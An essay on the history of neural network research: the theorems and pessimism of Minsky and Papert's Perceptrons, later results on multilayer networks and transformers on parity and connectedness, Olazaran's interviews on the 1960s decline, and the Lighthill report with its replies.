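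A different argument covers detectors that each take input from a limited number of squares anywhere in the picture. In a grid 400 squares wide and 21 high, squares count as joined if they share a side. If the 11 odd-numbered rows are all black, the figure is connected if and only if each of the 10 rows between them contains at least one black square. A perceptron that recognises connectedness can therefore check whether any of those 10 rows is empty.

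Only the number of black squares in each row matters for this check, so averaging as before turns the weighted sum into a polynomial of degree at most k in the ten row counts. For each whole number t from 0 to 20, there is a picture whose row counts are (t − 1)², (t − 3)² and so on up to (t − 19)², since no count exceeds 361 and each row has 400 squares. The answer must be no when t is odd, because one row is empty, and yes when t is even, because no row is. The sum therefore crosses the threshold 20 times as t goes from 0 to 20. Each count is quadratic in t, so the sum is a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k. Crossing the threshold 20 times requires a degree of at least 20, so k is at least 10.

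The bound is only ten squares for a grid of 8,400, but the same proof works for taller and wider grids, and the bound rises without limit as they grow. For a grid of 100 by 100 squares whose opposite edges join up, Minsky and Papert put the requirement at "many hundreds" of squares per detector, which is too many for the detectors to be usefully described as simple or local.

A perceptron of order 4 can compute the number of separate pieces in a figure minus the number of holes. It counts the black squares, subtracts the pairs that share a side, and adds back the two-by-two blocks. This number doesn't show whether a figure is connected, because a solid disc scores 1 and so do two separate pieces if one of them has a hole. The book includes a proof that this number is essentially the only information about how a figure is connected that perceptrons of fixed order can compute.

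A small conventional program, by contrast, can determine whether the figure is connected by moving around the picture and storing only two positions at a time. The comparison was fair in that both methods had the same task. But a person wrote the program with connectedness in mind, whereas Rosenblatt's detectors were usually random, and the theorems don't address whether a program could have learned the method from examples.

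### Where the proofs stopped

The theorems in *Perceptrons* apply to machines with one trained layer and restricted detectors. Rosenblatt had considered a wider range of machines. According to *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"*, researchers at the time understood perceptrons to include machines with more layers and even loops.

An extra layer of ordinary units makes parity easy to compute. With 20 inputs, the network can use 20 intermediate units, each of which adds up all the inputs. The first unit switches on if at least one input is active, the second if at least two are, and so on. The final unit adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. If seven inputs are active, the first seven units are on and the result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If eight are active, it is 0. This is consistent with the theorem because every intermediate unit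 is connected to all 20 inputs. But the network uses 20 intermediate units instead of more than a million products, and every weight is 1 or −1.

Minsky and Papert included machines of this type in their list of perceptrons, naming them after the physicist Augusto Gamba. They also pointed out that an entire computer can be built from threshold units, so they knew that multilayer networks could represent these functions.

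Near its end, *Perceptrons* makes three remarks about multilayer networks. If a network has loops, it raises all the questions of the general theory of computing machines. If it has no loops and each unit takes input from only a limited number of units in the layer below, a fixed number of layers limits the network to a fixed order. For example, with three intermediate layers and at most ten connections into each intermediate unit, no unit in the top intermediate layer depends on more than 1,000 inputs, so the network can't compute parity on 1,001. If a network without loops has no limit on connections, it can compute anything and there is nothing interesting to prove.

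The second remark is a real but narrow result about multilayer networks. Minsky and Papert's pessimistic conclusion went beyond it. They listed the perceptron's virtues, such as its linearity and its learning theorem, and wrote that there was "no reason to suppose" that any of them would carry over to more layers. They then gave their "intuitive judgment" that the extension was sterile.

Minsky and Papert seem to have been discouraging the engineering of multilayer networks as well as the mathematics, and the theorems did not justify that. In the introduction, they doubted that any good could come of experiments that ignored what happens when a small model grows. One could read "sterile" as a remark about mathematics, meaning that multilayer networks would not lead to good theorems, and the list of virtues supports this reading to some extent. But most readers wanted to know whether such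 networks were worth building, and the passage did not mention that this was a different question.

### The connectionists' reply and the 1988 defence

The best-known reply was *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985). They didn't dispute the theorems. They called the analysis of networks without hidden units "very careful" and credited Minsky and Papert with pointing out that enough hidden units can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. In their view, the remaining problem was how to train those units.

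In their example of an XOR network, the two inputs connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1, and also to a hidden unit that switches on only when both inputs are on. The hidden unit connects to the output with a weight of −2. This is the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ again, with the hidden unit in place of the product. In a 1960s perceptron, somebody had to supply that detector or hope that a random one would work, whereas backpropagation offered a way to learn it.

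Rumelhart and colleagues had no guarantee that training would succeed. A network with hidden units can get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though a much better setting exists. They concluded from their simulations that this "apparently fatal" problem was "irrelevant in a wide variety of learning tasks". That was an empirical claim about small networks, based on the sort of evidence that Minsky and Papert distrusted.

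Minsky and Papert reissued Perceptrons in 1988 with a new chapter. Papert summarised its argument as being that the new theories might be "built on quicksand", because they rested on toy problems and nobody had shown that the results would hold for problems of realistic size. He also thought the successes owed little to better machines, since the famous demonstrations ran on small computers and researchers "could have" run them in 1970.

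Papert supported this with what he called the cost of superposition. A network can easily learn to detect "first input only" or "second input only", but learning both in the same network is harder. The book has a more extreme case. Divide the inputs into three equal groups, A, B and C. One perceptron of order 1 can compute whether more inputs are active in A than in C, and another can compute whether more are active in B than in C. But a perceptron of any fixed order cannot compute whether both are true once the groups are large enough. Papert wanted connectionists to show that their networks did not have the same problem.

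That request was sensible, but this theorem was a poor reason to expect trouble. A multilayer network can compute each of the two comparisons in its own unit and add a third unit that switches on when both are on. The difficulty comes from forcing everything into a single weighted sum, which the newer networks avoided. Papert had a stronger point when he noted that even the newer XOR network learned slowly.

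Papert was also more even-handed than his reputation suggests. He wrote that networks "scale very badly", but he said the same of programs that rely on brute-force search, and he criticised Allen Newell's hopes for a single universal mechanism as well as the connectionists'. His mistake was to treat the lack of a theory of large networks as grounds for a confident forecast about them, when it meant that he didn't know how they would scale either.

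### What multilayer networks can represent and learn

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired, if the layer is large enough. Minsky and Papert had already conceded the equivalent point for inputs of 0 and 1, so his theorem doesn't refute them. It also puts no useful limit on the number of units needed, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the weights.

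Parity still illustrates the gap between representing a function and learning it. Suppose the right answer is the parity of some hidden group of inputs, and a network has to discover the group from random examples. With 30 inputs there are about a billion possible groups. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all combinations of input values, so a guess that is wrong about a single member of the group does no better than chance. Backpropagation therefore has hardly any of the small improvements it relies on to find the answer.

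In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah made this precise by measuring how much the gradient, which tells the network how to change its weights, depends on which group is the right one. The average squared difference shrinks in proportion to 1/2ⁿ for n inputs, so ordinary noise and rounding soon obscure it as n grows. In their experiments, a network trained on 30 inputs did no better than chance. The bound doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, but the argument that training must fail assumes that the gradients are not perfectly precise.

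Other methods learn parity easily when the answers contain no errors. Each example gives an equation, and elementary algebra finds the relevant inputs from only slightly more examples than there are inputs. The difficulty therefore comes from this way of learning rather than from the task. Parity also isn't typical of what people want neural networks to do. Changing one relevant input always reverses parity, whereas changing one pixel in a photograph of a cat almost never makes it a photograph of something else.

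*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer trained with gradients of limited precision needs very many steps to learn parity if it sees only the final answers. If the training data also include the parities of pairs of inputs, then of pairs of those pairs, and so on, a single update can be enough. Each intermediate step is an XOR, so a task of high order becomes a series of tasks of order 2. This fits Minsky and Papert's view that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure".

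### Transformers and serial computation

Minsky and Papert's contrast between parallel machines and step-by-step programs also appears in the theory of transformers. When a transformer answers immediately, the input passes through a fixed number of layers, so a longer input does not get more sequential steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown that, if the transformer's numbers have modest precision, a network of threshold units with a fixed number of layers can do the same computation. The number of units grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

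Such a network can represent parity, as the example with 20 intermediate units shows, but connectedness is probably different. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal considered whether a path of links joins two points, a broader problem than the book's problem about pictures on a grid. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this broader problem for inputs of every size. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold networks of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. NC¹ is the class that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Computer scientists widely believed that the classes differ, but nobody had proved it when the paper appeared.

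The same paper proves that a fairly small amount of extra depth is enough. A network can find which points are one link apart, then two, then four, so ten doublings cover paths of up to 1,024 links. The limit therefore applies only when inputs keep growing, and a sufficiently deep transformer can handle every case below a certain size.

A transformer can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, because it reads each step before producing the next and so can work serially. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that if the number of written steps can grow as a power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. To test for a path, for instance, a transformer could list the points it has reached and keep adding their neighbours.

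*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri et al., 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each attention head (the part that looks up information elsewhere in the input) can look at only one position at a time. It proves, without relying on any unproved assumption, that the number of written steps this transformer needs for parity grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Real transformers spread their attention over many positions, so the result does not apply to them directly, but it closely resembles Minsky and Papert's result about detectors that each see only a small part of the input.

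### Judging the criticism

The theorems in *Perceptrons* were correct. Minsky and Papert also rightly warned that a machine may be able to represent a function but need weights too large, or training too long, to be practical. These points were relevant at the time because supporters of the perceptron often relied on a learning theorem that gave no practical limit on training time. Minsky and Papert were also right that some tasks are much easier to do in sequence than all at once.

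It was reasonable in 1969 to doubt that anyone could train multilayer networks, because no learning rule for them was as powerful as the perceptron's guaranteed rule. Rumelhart and colleagues still described the lack of such a rule as the central problem sixteen years later. It was also reasonable in 1988 to ask for evidence that the new networks would work at a larger size.

The judgment that more layers would be sterile went beyond the proofs, because the theorems that made perceptrons look weak mostly relied on restrictions that an extra layer could remove. Treating parity and connectedness as a guide to what such machines would be good for also went beyond them. Minsky and Papert remarked that only the most advanced animals can grasp connectedness. An animal that can't may still recognise its food, its young and its enemies, so a machine that fails the same test might still be very useful.

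A careful reader could distinguish the theorems in Perceptrons from the book's pessimism at the time. A mathematician who reviewed it in 1972 praised it highly and accepted that perceptrons were far from universal. But he rejected its general hostility to universal methods, pointing out that nobody had discovered anything like the laws of thermodynamics that would rule out a simple mechanism as intelligent as a person.

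## Interviews and archives on how neural networks lost support in the 1960s

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed people involved at the time to investigate whether *Perceptrons* ended research on neural networks. He found that two of the three main research groups had left the field before the book came out in 1969. Many accounts nonetheless credit the book with ending the research. Popular Science's *From the archives*, for example, dates the start of the AI winter to it. If they are right, Minsky and Papert's guess that more layers would prove sterile was partly self-fulfilling for a while.

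### Olazaran's interviews and documents

For his 1991 thesis, Olazaran interviewed 42 people, 37 of them in the United States between October and December 1989. They included Minsky, Papert, several researchers who had built neural networks in the 1960s, and two former officials of the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for the perceptron. He compared their memories with scientific papers, technical reports to sponsors and newspaper articles.

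He could not interview Rosenblatt, who had died in a sailing accident in 1971, or David Block, the Cornell mathematician who had defended the perceptron in print. Rosenblatt also left little of his own voice in the archives, according to Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) in *Perceptron*, a book of poems about him.

Olazaran organised his findings around two ideas from the sociologist Harry Collins. Interpretative flexibility means people can draw different conclusions from the same result. Closure is the process by which a field settles on one of them, even though people could have gone on arguing. In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), he traced closure separately for the groups led by Bernard Widrow at Stanford University, by Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and by Rosenblatt.

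In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran used the term "official history" for the story that Minsky and Papert's proofs forced researchers to abandon neural networks. He argued that this story arose from the success of symbolic AI, which by then had its own funding and authorities. The story helped to justify their position. Specialists had been much more divided about what the proofs meant.

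### What Rosenblatt claimed

In July 1958, ONR announced its support for the perceptron at a press conference in Washington. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to a second article in the paper, Rosenblatt himself expected later perceptrons to recognise people and call out their names, and thought instant translation of speech was only one more step away, though a difficult one.

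The demonstration gave little support to any of this. A perceptron simulated on an IBM 704 classified squares as being on the left or right of a field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. As Olazaran explains, the perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped, not by their shape. A square on the left overlaps with a triangle on the left but not with a square on the right. The perceptron could therefore tell left from right, but it could not have told squares from triangles if they had appeared on either side at random.

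Rosenblatt later blamed the newspapers, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Marshall Yovits, the ONR official responsible for the project, recalled that his office had welcomed the publicity because it needed public support. But Rosenblatt also exaggerated. In 1959 he wrote that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

Rosenblatt was much franker in his 1962 book, which listed fifteen unsolved problems. These included how to train the earlier layers of a network efficiently and how to separate a figure from its background, which he counted among "the most baffling impediments" to progress. A specialist who read the book would have known the perceptron's main weaknesses seven years before *Perceptrons*, though not how general or severe they were. His prediction about translation was unreasonable because he had no evidence that one more step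 would be enough, but it would be unfair to judge his whole research programme by what he told reporters in 1958.

### Widrow's group

Widrow gave up neural networks because he could not train more than one layer and because his methods were working well elsewhere. His group's machine, the Madaline, had a layer of trainable units that each output +1 or −1, followed by a fixed unit that output the majority value.

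The fixed majority rule made it easy to decide which unit to correct. Suppose five units have weighted sums of −1.5, −0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.1. Three units output −1 and two output +1, so the machine's output is −1. If the correct output is +1, changing one unit's output is enough, and the unit at −0.2 needs the smallest change. The training procedure therefore adjusts only that unit's weights.

This reasoning fails if the second layer is trainable too, because a wrong answer may mean that a unit in the first layer gave the wrong output or that the second layer gave the unit's output the wrong weight. In 1962 Widrow reported some success with a small network of three units feeding a fourth, but he had no general rule that worked for larger networks. He told Olazaran that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

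The rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had invented for training a single unit proved useful in antennas, where it could automatically reduce interference from a particular direction. Engineers at Bell Laboratories later used adaptive filters to cancel echoes on telephone lines. Once neural networks were unpopular, Widrow's group changed what "adaline", the name of its basic unit, stood for, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element".

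### The SRI group

Rosenblatt had interested the SRI group in neural networks. In about 1959 he visited the institute looking for engineers who could build a better adjustable weight. His own machine used motors to turn electrical controls, and with 512 weights it filled a room. Rosen and his colleagues used magnetic cores instead and built a machine called Minos with 6,600 adjustable weights. The US Army paid for the work from April 1960 to January 1966.

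The results were not encouraging. In one early test, Minos had to classify 75 slides of military map symbols. After 75 passes through the set, it still made about five errors per pass. The researchers then stopped training because the projector broke. They had tested Minos only on the slides used for training, so the result didn't show how it would do on new ones.

Rosen recalled that money was running out and that further improvements were getting harder. He and Nils Nilsson, another leading member of the group, said that they had failed to find a way to train a second layer. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, Nilsson calls this the main reason neural networks fell out of favour in the 1960s. The robot Shakey was the symbolic AI project that the SRI group began after giving up neural networks, but the same article wrongly describes it as an early neural network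 success.

Symbolic AI also attracted the group for its own sake. A 1963 program by Larry Roberts of MIT impressed two members by turning photographs of blocks into line drawings and comparing them with stored knowledge of shapes. The group hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's students, so that it could learn the programming language used in symbolic AI.

Minsky had been a consultant to the group, and Olazaran thinks he probably influenced its change of direction. Rosen remembered Minsky attacking its work. But Rosen gave lack of money and progress as the reasons for stopping, and these are enough to explain the decision, though Minsky's criticism may have made it easier.

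### Rosenblatt's last years

Rosenblatt kept working on neural networks until his death. His last perceptron project was called Tobermory, after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. According to Richard O'Brien, who headed his division at Cornell, Rosenblatt wanted it to see a mouse run across the room, hear the squeak, and say aloud what the animal was.

Rosenblatt could not get enough money to build machines as large as he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research throughout the 1960s, told Olazaran that its grants were around $40,000 to $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. He said Rosenblatt failed to attract that much because he was not offering a large practical return. Yovits added that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

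O'Brien gave a different account in a speech after Rosenblatt's death in 1971, saying that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until a few years earlier. He blamed the loss of funding on the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that military agencies should support only research directly relevant to military needs. The two accounts may differ because O'Brien was counting all of Rosenblatt's grants, including any for his research on memory in rats and ways to detect planets around other stars.

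The amendment also makes it harder to blame *Perceptrons* for any money that Rosenblatt lost after 1969. It took effect about when people were first reading the book, so either could have caused a fall in his funding. The cause could also have been something else, since American spending on science had been growing more slowly since about 1965.

### Whether the book came before the decline

The table separates events with a record from the time from those that depend on later memories.

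| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 1958 | ONR publicises the perceptron | Newspapers of the time |
| April 1960 | The Army starts to fund Minos | Contract |
| 1961 | Minsky criticises perceptrons in print | Published paper |
| 1962 | Rosenblatt lists his unsolved problems | Published book |
| 1963–1965 | Minsky and Papert begin their joint study | Later memories, which disagree |
| January 1966 | The Army's funding for Minos ends | Contract |
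| By 1967 | Widrow's group publishes on adaptive antennas | Published paper |
| Mid to late 1960s | Rosenblatt fails to get money for a large machine | Interviews in 1989 |
| 1969 | *Perceptrons* appears | Published book |

*Perceptrons* cannot have caused Widrow's group or the SRI group to leave, because both left before it was published. If Denicoff is right, it also wasn't why Rosenblatt failed to get more money. The official history is therefore wrong about the start of the decline.

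Minsky and Papert's arguments may still have contributed, because people knew some of them long before the book. In 1961 Minsky wrote that perceptrons with random connections would probably never recognise the class of figures made of two separate parts, an early version of the book's argument about connectedness. He was also debating Rosenblatt at conferences. Olazaran dates the joint study from 1963, when Papert arrived at MIT, whereas Minsky connected it with worries that people had by 1965. Olazaran concludes that their main arguments were well known by the mid-1960s and had deepened the crisis. The 1961 paper supports the claim that the arguments were well known, but the claim that they deepened the crisis depends more on what his interviewees remembered.

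*Perceptrons* probably did more to keep people away afterwards. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s, wrote that everyone who did so could attest to the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility. Even so, researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States continued to study how networks store memories and organise themselves, though mostly as part of psychology and brain research.

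### Different conclusions from the same proofs

Block's 1970 review of *Perceptrons* illustrates interpretative flexibility. He did not dispute that perceptrons are bad at parity and connectedness, but pointed out that people are bad at them too. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots. The book's cover showed two spiral-like patterns, and a reader can hardly tell by looking which one is connected. Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception, so for him a machine with the same weakness could count as a success.

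That was a fair reply on those two tasks, but also a convenient one. Olazaran notes that supporters of neural networks tended to bring up the brain only when their machines failed. Block's argument also didn't apply to the figure-ground problem that had troubled Rosenblatt, since people are very good at seeing where an object ends and its background begins.

Block also argued that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure". Rosenblatt's group had studied the simple perceptron first because it was easiest to analyse, and had always meant to move on to networks with more layers. Widrow similarly called the book's results "pretty much irrelevant" in 1989, because his group had been working with much more sophisticated networks. The theorems did not cover those networks, but Widrow had stopped working on them because he could not train them, so they were weak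 evidence against Minsky and Papert's pessimism.

Olazaran also argues that historians must not explain the outcome of the dispute by saying that the winning side was technically superior, because the dispute itself decides which side people regard as superior. This rule is sensible as a protection against hindsight. Neither symbolic AI's later dominance nor the present success of neural networks proves which side had the better case in 1965.

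But the rule goes too far if it makes technical failure seem unimportant. Both sides agreed that nobody had a good general method of training multilayer networks. J. K. Hawkins said so in a 1961 review, as did Rosenblatt in his 1962 book and Nilsson in his 1965 book. Olazaran suggests that by concentrating on this problem in 1969, Minsky and Papert helped to "construct" it as the one that was holding the field back. They certainly made it more famous, but Widrow and the SRI group already knew it was important and had spent years trying to solve it.

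Researchers still had to decide how to respond to the failure. They could keep looking for a training method, wait for better machines or work on something else. Money and access to computers strongly influenced their choice. ARPA was paying for computers at a few centres of symbolic AI, but Rosen's group at SRI had to build its networks by hand until June 1964, when it got a computer for simulations. A researcher with a computer could try a new idea by changing a program, while Rosen's group had needed to change the hardware.

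### What people could still remember in 1989

Widrow linked his loss of interest in neural networks to Hoff's departure for Intel "in about 1965 or 1966". Intel was not founded until 1968, so his date cannot be right, though he may remember correctly why he changed direction. His group's 1967 paper on antennas shows that the new work was under way before *Perceptrons* appeared.

Minsky's memory for numbers was also unreliable. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, he and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons. Twenty years later he told Olazaran that there had been "maybe thousands of projects" in the early 1960s. The higher number makes the field's collapse, and the book's part in it, look much more dramatic.

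People also described their own roles differently as the reputation of neural networks changed. In a 1981 *New Yorker* profile, Minsky said that his book with Papert had "put a stop" to papers on perceptrons and was so thorough that it left nothing for students to do. By 1988, when neural networks were popular again, he reportedly regretted the book's chilling effect. That year Papert admitted that he was not a neutral observer, and complained that the usual history gave him a part in a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

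Hindsight may also have affected the reasons the interviewees gave. By 1989, backpropagation had made training multilayer networks the best-known problem in the field's history. Anyone who had left in the 1960s could now say that they had failed for lack of a single method, which sounds better than saying that they had lost interest or gone where the funding was. The papers of 1961 to 1965 show that the interviewees knew about the problem at the time, but not whether it mattered more to Rosen than the end of his Army contract.

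Interviews are still the best evidence for things that nobody wrote down. Researchers seldom publish their failures, so without Widrow's account we would know much less about how hard he tried. His admission is also more believable because it is unflattering. Rosen said that his group needed one and a half to two years to persuade ARPA to pay for a robot, partly because some people there disliked perceptrons. Nobody would have written that in a proposal to ARPA, and it suggests that the field had a bad reputation with its most important funder before Minsky and Papert's book appeared.

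### Competition for money and the charge of bias

Minsky and Papert had a stake in the failure of neural networks. They worked at a centre that ARPA supported. Minsky told Olazaran that people building perceptrons were "trying to get money to build bigger machines" without seeming to get anywhere. In *Perceptrons*, he and Papert described their motive as a "therapeutic compulsion" to protect engineering and AI from a misconception.

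The most damaging evidence against Minsky and Papert is weaker than it looks. Olazaran repeatedly uses the phrase "kill the perceptron" as an example of their rhetoric, but in the passage he quotes, the words are Jeremy Bernstein's, from his *New Yorker* profile of Minsky. Bernstein immediately softened them by adding "or, at least, to establish its limitations".

Their motive is a good reason to check their arguments, but it does not make the arguments wrong. Anyone could check the theorems, and they were correct. Bias more plausibly explains the guess about further layers, which was unproven and favoured their own approach. Even there, it is hard to tell bias from honest judgement, because Widrow and the SRI group, who had wanted multilayer networks to succeed, had also become discouraged.

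Rosenblatt's side was also competing for money, and it made bolder promises. The publicity that helped ONR justify his grant annoyed other researchers, who called him "a press agent's dream". Symbolic AI researchers were also willing to benefit from this kind of publicity. Rosen thought the 1970 *Life* article about Shakey contained a lot of rubbish, but he was pleased with the attention it brought.

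Symbolic AI researchers were least fair when they presented their approach as the only serious one. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, their influential 1963 collection of AI papers, saying that progress in that area was "barely discernible". In 1976 Newell and Simon went further and counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. By then neural network research, the main rival, had lost most of its people and money, so its failure to produce a competing theory was weak evidence that none was possible.

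### Shannon's forecast as a benchmark

Shannon wrote in a 1963 article that neural networks had a long-range future, but he expected little spectacular from them within a decade or two. According to Muehlhauser, Shannon thought in the same article that heuristic programming, Newell and Simon's symbolic approach, was "only in its infancy" and would make remarkable advances in the next ten or twenty years. He therefore preferred symbolic AI in the short run but did not dismiss neural networks.

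Shannon is a fair standard because his reasons, which were about the size and wiring of the brain, were available to anyone in 1963. Using him still carries a risk, because he is easy to choose now that we know he was right about the timing. The breakthrough he allowed for was in neurophysiology, and he did not foresee that a better training method would revive the field.

Judged against Shannon, Rosenblatt was much too optimistic in 1958 and Minsky and Papert were too pessimistic in 1969. Widrow and the SRI group made reasonable decisions, since researchers with careers to consider are not obliged to wait twenty years for results. ONR also acted reasonably, because small grants to a few people suited a method with distant prospects. ARPA had good reason to spend most of its money on symbolic AI. It had less reason to show no interest in neural networks, because it had millions to spend and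 could have kept a few people working on the training problem for a small fraction of the cost of one symbolic AI laboratory.

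## The Lighthill report and the figures on AI winters

In Britain, researchers in symbolic AI had to defend their funding in the early 1970s. The Science Research Council, the main source of money for university science, was getting more and more applications for AI research. In 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for advice. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow who had never worked on AI. He spent two months reading the literature and questioning researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The Council published it the following year with four replies, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

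### Lighthill's argument

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A was advanced automation, meant to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical. Category C used computers to build and test theories of the nervous system. Category B lay between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Its researchers made machines and programs that imitated human abilities in a small artificial world, such as a chessboard or a table of toy blocks, but did no useful job. Lighthill thought automation belonged with engineering, and studies of the nervous system with biology and psychology. On this view, AI made sense as a single field only if the work in category B was worth doing.

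Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and in brain research. He compared automation with the work of ordinary engineers in the same years, who had built, without AI, a system that landed airliners without a pilot's help. The regulator demanded a failure rate below one in ten million for that system. He thought the bridge between automation and brain research was failing. Programs did well only when programmers had put in a lot of human knowledge about one narrow task. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. The best chess programs played like an English county club player, and he gave most of the credit for that to the people who had supplied the criteria for judging positions.

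Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every step of a problem. If there are 10 choices at each step, a program that looks six steps ahead has to examine 10⁶, or a million, sequences. A computer a thousand times as fast can examine a billion in the same time, but can look only three steps further. If a heuristic rules out eight of the ten choices at each step, a program can look 20 steps ahead by examining about a million sequences (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). But people who know the problem well usually have to supply such a heuristic. Lighthill therefore saw the success of heuristics as a setback for the more extreme hopes of AI.

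Lighthill expected AI to break up over the next 25 years. Automation would join up with industry, studies of the nervous system would join biology and psychology, and work meant to bridge the two would lose prestige and then money. He also reported a general view that nobody would build a system in the twentieth century that could both learn and handle a large body of knowledge across many subjects. Because he refused to speculate beyond 2000, his predictions are easier to grade than those of Dreyfus, who set no date. But his readers at the Science Research Council could make the prediction about money come true themselves, and he acknowledged that the Council had great influence over the field's future in Britain.

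### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, proposed that B should stand for "basic" research. He thought this research had its own aim, finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and had produced most of the ideas used in the other categories. Lighthill had suggested that men might build robots to make up for being unable to bear children. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

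Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who largely agreed with Lighthill, disputed the claim about useful ideas, saying that programmers outside AI had thought of many of them first. However, he didn't want the Council to reject AI as a whole, because he thought the label covered activities too varied for any single policy, favourable or unfavourable, to make sense.

Donald Michie had the most to lose, because he led the robot research at Edinburgh University. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers use to test theories of airflow. Aerodynamics, not wind tunnels, connects the study of aeroplanes with the study of birds. Robots, he argued, were likewise equipment for testing a theory of intelligence, though he admitted that the theory was still primitive. He also complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their opinions, and had listed Minsky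 and McCarthy among his sources only because he had read their work.

Michie had a stake in the answer, and he used the same reply to ask for American computers. He also called Lighthill's categories misleading, although he had once divided the field in much the same way. In a 1964 survey of British computing, described in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), Michie drew the field as a dumb-bell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bar between them. The historian Jon Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his categories from Michie's diagram, directly or indirectly. But Michie had put machine intelligence at the automation end, close to the bar, so he could still object to Lighthill putting his robots in the bridge category between automation and brain research.

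McCarthy, at Stanford, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy, 1974) that Lighthill had left out the main business of AI, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is an animal or a machine. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. McCarthy also thought the comparison with automatic landing was unfair, because the landing system relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway and could not have landed on a dirt strip that might have cows on it.

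McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. He was right about the history, but researchers can know about an obstacle for twenty years without overcoming it. Sutherland gave a better answer, which was that nobody could yet tell how far good heuristics would go, so Lighthill's doubts about large bodies of knowledge were almost "an act of faith".

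McCarthy also acknowledged faults in the field. He said that too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that inventors of general problem-solving methods had published predictions that failed. He called AI "only moderately successful" so far. He had also bet £250 that chess programs would be much better by 1978, and lost when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program that year.

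### How the Council steered the review

After working through Lighthill's and Michie's papers, Agar concludes that the Council steered the review beforehand, although it appeared to be independent. He also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. In the early 1950s, according to an obituary that Agar cites, Lighthill waited sixteen months to publish a paper on the noise made by moving air so that he could rewrite it for designers of aircraft engines. With this outlook, he might well have disliked the bridge without any steering. But a funder can get the answer it wants without dictating it, by choosing a reviewer whose opinions it already knows.

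The historian Thomas Haigh goes further, writing in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify ending its support for Michie's laboratory. The Council had reasons to be unhappy with Edinburgh. Howe, who led one of the research groups there, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the Council invited Lighthill to review the field after learning that the senior staff were quarrelling. Another member of staff, in an interview for Archives of IT, remembered the general meetings of those years as "riotous". Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, adds that Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers, and that the Council seems to have worried about the cost.

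All of this fits Haigh's account, but it also fits a weaker one in which the Council wanted an excuse to refuse expensive requests and had not yet decided to get rid of anyone. In the most suggestive document, a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote approvingly that his report had helped the university keep its main AI work going while "Michie moved to the sidelines". The letter is good evidence that Lighthill liked the result, but weaker evidence of what the Council intended eleven years earlier, so Agar's more cautious wording seems safer.

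### Whether a steered review can be right

Any steer Lighthill received may explain why he reached his conclusions, but readers can still check many of them against the evidence. Anyone could find out how well chess programs played in 1972, or read the 1966 American review that had condemned machine translation. The steer matters more where readers had to take Lighthill's word. He wrote that most AI researchers confessed to disappointment, but he didn't identify them, and Sutherland replied that a visit to the AI laboratory at MIT would soon dispel that impression. Lighthill also left all his comments on particular British projects out of the published version, so its readers could not judge whether he had been fair to Michie.

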